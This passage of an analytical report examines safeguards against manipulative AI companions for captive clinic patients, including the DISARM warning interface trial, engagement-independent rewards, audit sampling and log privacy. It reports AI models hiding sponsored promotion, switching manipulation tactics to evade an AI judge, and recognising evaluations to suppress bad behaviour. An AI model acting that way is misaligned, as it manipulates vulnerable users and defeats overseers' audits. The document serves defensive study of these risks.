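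These rules come close to the six questions, and a clinic could copy them into a contract. But they describe how a company wants its models to behave, and training doesn't always achieve that. In the e-book experiment, leading models followed instructions to promote sponsored books and hide the promotion. A vendor can also build its product on an open model whose developer has made no such commitments.

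### Disclosure

The simplest safeguard is to tell people what is influencing them. Since August 2026 the AI Act has required chatbots to identify themselves as AI. This prevents one kind of deception but does little against persuasion in general. Chatbots weakened belief in conspiracy theories even when people knew they were talking to a machine, and sponsorship labels made no clear difference to which e-books people chose.

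Disclosure can even backfire. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people who learned of an adviser's bias could feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. A patient who depends on the bedside system might react the same way, because rejecting its advice after it disclosed a bias could feel like an accusation.

Repetition can also weaken a disclosure. If a companion talked to a patient on and off for 16 hours a day and reminded her every three hours that it was an AI, she would hear more than 100 reminders in three weeks and would probably stop noticing them. A disclosure is more useful when it comes with the particular message and states the interest behind it: "The company that makes this stairlift pays for me to mention it."

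### An interface that flags manipulation

DISARM, an experimental chat interface, gives this more specific kind of disclosure. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warns that the chatbot could be manipulative and names the type of pressure in its latest message. From then on, a small tag marks each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users can open the reply to see the relevant words highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it may serve. A summary resembling a nutrition label counts the tactics used so far.

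Smith and colleagues first tried a prototype on 12 people, who ignored a detailed panel beside the chat because it contained too much information. The researchers replaced the panel with the short summary, then ran a randomised trial with 488 American adults, who asked a chatbot for advice on one of eight topics. In every conversation, the chatbot had a harmful hidden goal, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. The interface flagged the chatbot's tactics for 238 people, while the other 250 saw an ordinary chat.

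Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging seven to ten messages.

| Measure | Ordinary chat | With DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the harmful belief | 15.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Increase in confidence in their own rating | 11.2 points | 10.7 points |
| Trust in the chatbot's good intentions, from 1 to 7 | 5.0 | 3.5 |

The interface cut the shift by 78%. Adjusted for topic, the difference was 12.1 points, with a margin of error of about 4. The effect was much clearer than that of the e-book labels, perhaps because DISARM explained how each message worked instead of only marking a sponsor.

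People rarely confronted the chatbot about its motives. In the DISARM group, they did so in 4.6% of their messages and continued without resistance in 40.5%. Those who resisted less tended to shift more towards the harmful belief. This doesn't show that resisting protected people, because those who were harder to persuade may have resisted more.

DISARM's main weakness is that it relied on the chatbot's own plan to identify what to flag. The researchers had the chatbot choose a tactic and a hidden aim before writing each reply, and the interface read these. A vendor with something to hide wouldn't hand over such a plan. A system that had learned manipulation through training might not write one, or might describe its advice as good for the user, as the model trained by Williams and colleagues did.

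Smith and colleagues also tried to detect the tactics from the text alone and gave up. Two researchers labelled 100 replies, and their agreement was 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's labels matched theirs at only 0.01 to 0.11 on the same scale, so its flags would have been little better than random.

The trial had no group in which the interface monitored an honest chatbot, so it can't show whether such warnings would also make people reject good advice. That would be a serious problem if a patient began to doubt a true warning about a wet floor. The researchers tested all the features together, so a plain notice might have worked nearly as well. The test also lasted only one session, and the effect might fade after a week. Only 14 participants were over 65, and all of them could read a screen.

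### Rewards that don't depend on use

Changing the reward removes one reason for the system to produce manipulation, while a warning deals with manipulation after the system has produced it. The clinic could pay the vendor a fixed amount per patient per day, regardless of how much the patient talks, and forbid the vendor to use time, messages or visits as a measure of success when it trains or compares versions of the system.

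The evidence is encouraging but indirect. In simulations by Carroll and colleagues, changing the reward reduced the shifts in users' preferences but also lowered engagement somewhat. Flourish, the one companion app in De Freitas and colleagues' audit that never pressured users to stay, was also the only one that sold no premium extras.

A fixed fee can still fail because the clinic's contract doesn't change how the developer trained the underlying model. That training may have used ratings from millions of users of an ordinary chat app. The vendor should therefore state what the developer rewarded as well as what the vendor itself rewards.

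A replacement measure can also create new problems. Paying for high satisfaction rewards the system for flattering patients, and paying for short stays rewards it for making them overconfident. A follow-up interview a month after discharge is harder for the system to influence, because the patient no longer hears from it every day. But three weeks with the system may have changed what she thinks of it, so the clinic should compare her answers with what she said she wanted on admission.

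### Training against flattery and deception

Developers can also train a model to avoid flattery and lies. They might test it on disputes where the user is wrong, reward honest answers, and check that it still answers honestly on new examples.

This suggests that developers may be able to fix such faults quickly once they can measure them. But manipulation is hard to measure, as the low agreement in DISARM's labelling test shows. Small open models may also respond differently from the larger ones that companies sell.

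Training against a faulty measure can hide the problem. If a developer penalises a model whenever an AI judge finds one of the eight tactics on Google DeepMind's list, the model could learn to stop using guilt and rely on charm, which isn't on the list. Williams and colleagues saw a similar switch in the booking task when they filtered bad conversations out of the training data. A developer should therefore keep some tests out of training, and measure whether people's decisions change as well as whether the banned phrases disappear.

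### Limits on sensing emotions and starting conversations

It is harder for a system to time a sales pitch to a patient's fear if it can't detect that fear. Article 5 of the AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. In a clinic, the ban protects nurses, who are at work, but not patients.

The Act also requires operators to tell people when they use emotion recognition on them. But it defines emotion recognition only as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a voice or face, so a guess based on the songs a patient chooses probably wouldn't count.

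A complete ban on sensing could cause staff to miss a tremor in the patient's voice that may be the first sign of pain or delirium. The clinic could instead let the monitoring software estimate distress and alert a nurse, while preventing the companion software that chooses songs and replies from receiving the estimate. The barrier has to be technical, because if the companion could read the estimate and were only instructed to ignore it, one careless update could remove the protection. Even a technical barrier is only partial, since a conversational model may also infer distress from the patient's words.

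Limits on unprompted contact are easier to check. If a system suggests a longer stay five times a day, the patient hears it 105 times in three weeks. If a rule lets the system raise the subject once, and again only when she asks or a clinician reports something new, she might hear it two or three times. Safety alarms would be exempt.

No trial has yet tested such a limit on patients. The closest evidence comes from the companion experiments, where a single message sent after the user said "goodbye" kept people chatting longer. A rule that the system must stop when the user says "goodnight" would block that tactic.

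A system could evade a limit that counts only the conversations it starts. For example, when a patient asks about the weather, the system could bring up a decision she faces by mentioning that the steps outside her house will be icy. The limit should therefore count how often the system brings up a decision, including in its answers to unrelated questions.

### Independent logs and audits

An audit can find manipulation that the patient never noticed if the auditor sees what the system said, withheld and delayed. The vendor shouldn't control the only copy of the log or choose which days the auditor reads. The auditor also needs the operator's instructions, the reward and the results of earlier tests.

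The size of the sample matters. If an auditor reads 300 randomly chosen replies and finds no manipulation, the true rate is probably below 1%:

Upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ number of replies = 3 ÷ 300 = 1%

This is an approximate 95% limit, and it assumes the auditor recognises every manipulative reply. A system with a rate just under 1% that sends a patient 200 replies a day could still send nearly two manipulative ones daily.

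Random sampling works badly when a system targets a few people. Suppose it manipulates only the most susceptible 2% of patients, in 10% of its replies to them. If all patients receive equally many replies, only 0.2% of replies are manipulative, and an auditor who reads 300 at random has a 55% chance of finding none. The auditor should also select some patients, including recently bereaved or confused ones, and read a longer stretch of each one's log.

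A system may also behave differently during a test. One of the European Commission's examples of a deceptive technique is an AI system that learns to recognise an evaluation and stops its bad behaviour until the evaluation ends. Logs from ordinary nights on the ward are harder to fake than a demonstration, and unannounced tests should look like normal use.

Logs create their own risk, as the bankruptcy of Character.AI's owner shows. According to the National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512* (2026), 40 state attorneys general warned the court in October 2026 that the company held chats in which users had disclosed emotional and health information. By November the archives of more than 21 million users were up for sale. The only known bidder would have been free to ignore deletion requests and resell the conversations, the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN reported in *Збанкрутілий ШІ-стартап виставив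 на торги особисті чати 21 млн користувачів* (2026).

A patient's log may contain her fears, her family quarrels and the hours when she was confused, all of which would help a later manipulator. The clinic, not the vendor, should store the log. It should bar the vendor from treating the log as an asset or using it for training, and delete it once the period for complaints has passed.

### Safeguards for someone who cannot leave

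Any safeguard that depends on the user's response protects a captive patient less well than a person at home. Someone at home who learns that a chatbot is manipulating them can close it, while the patient can only argue with it or try to ignore it.

| Safeguard | Who has to act | Value to a captive patient |
|---|---|---|
| General disclosure | The patient | Low, and lower still if she is confused |
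| Flags on particular messages | The patient, unless staff receive them too | Some while she is lucid |
| Rewards separate from use | The vendor and the model's developer | High, because she can't punish bad service by leaving |
| Training against flattery and deception | The developer | Possibly useful, but hard for the clinic to verify |
| Limits on sensing and contact | The clinic and the vendor | High if separate software enforces them |
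| Logs and audits | An independent reviewer | High if someone reads them in time and can stop the system |

DISARM gives some reason to think that warnings can help even when people can't leave the conversation. Its participants had to send at least seven messages, yet the beliefs of those who saw warnings shifted much less on average than the beliefs of those who didn't. But the participants were healthy and knew the session would soon end.

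Smith and colleagues also worry that a warning system could become a "protective honeypot", which reassures people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot. They suggest helping users move to another chatbot, a human adviser or no chatbot at all. A patient in bed may be unable to switch by herself, so the clinic should do it for her. If a reviewer or a nurse finds a serious violation, the companion should go silent while the safety monitoring continues, and a member of staff should explain to her what happened. The companion should return only after somebody outside the vendor has checked the repair, and only if the patient has said, while lucid, that she wants it back.
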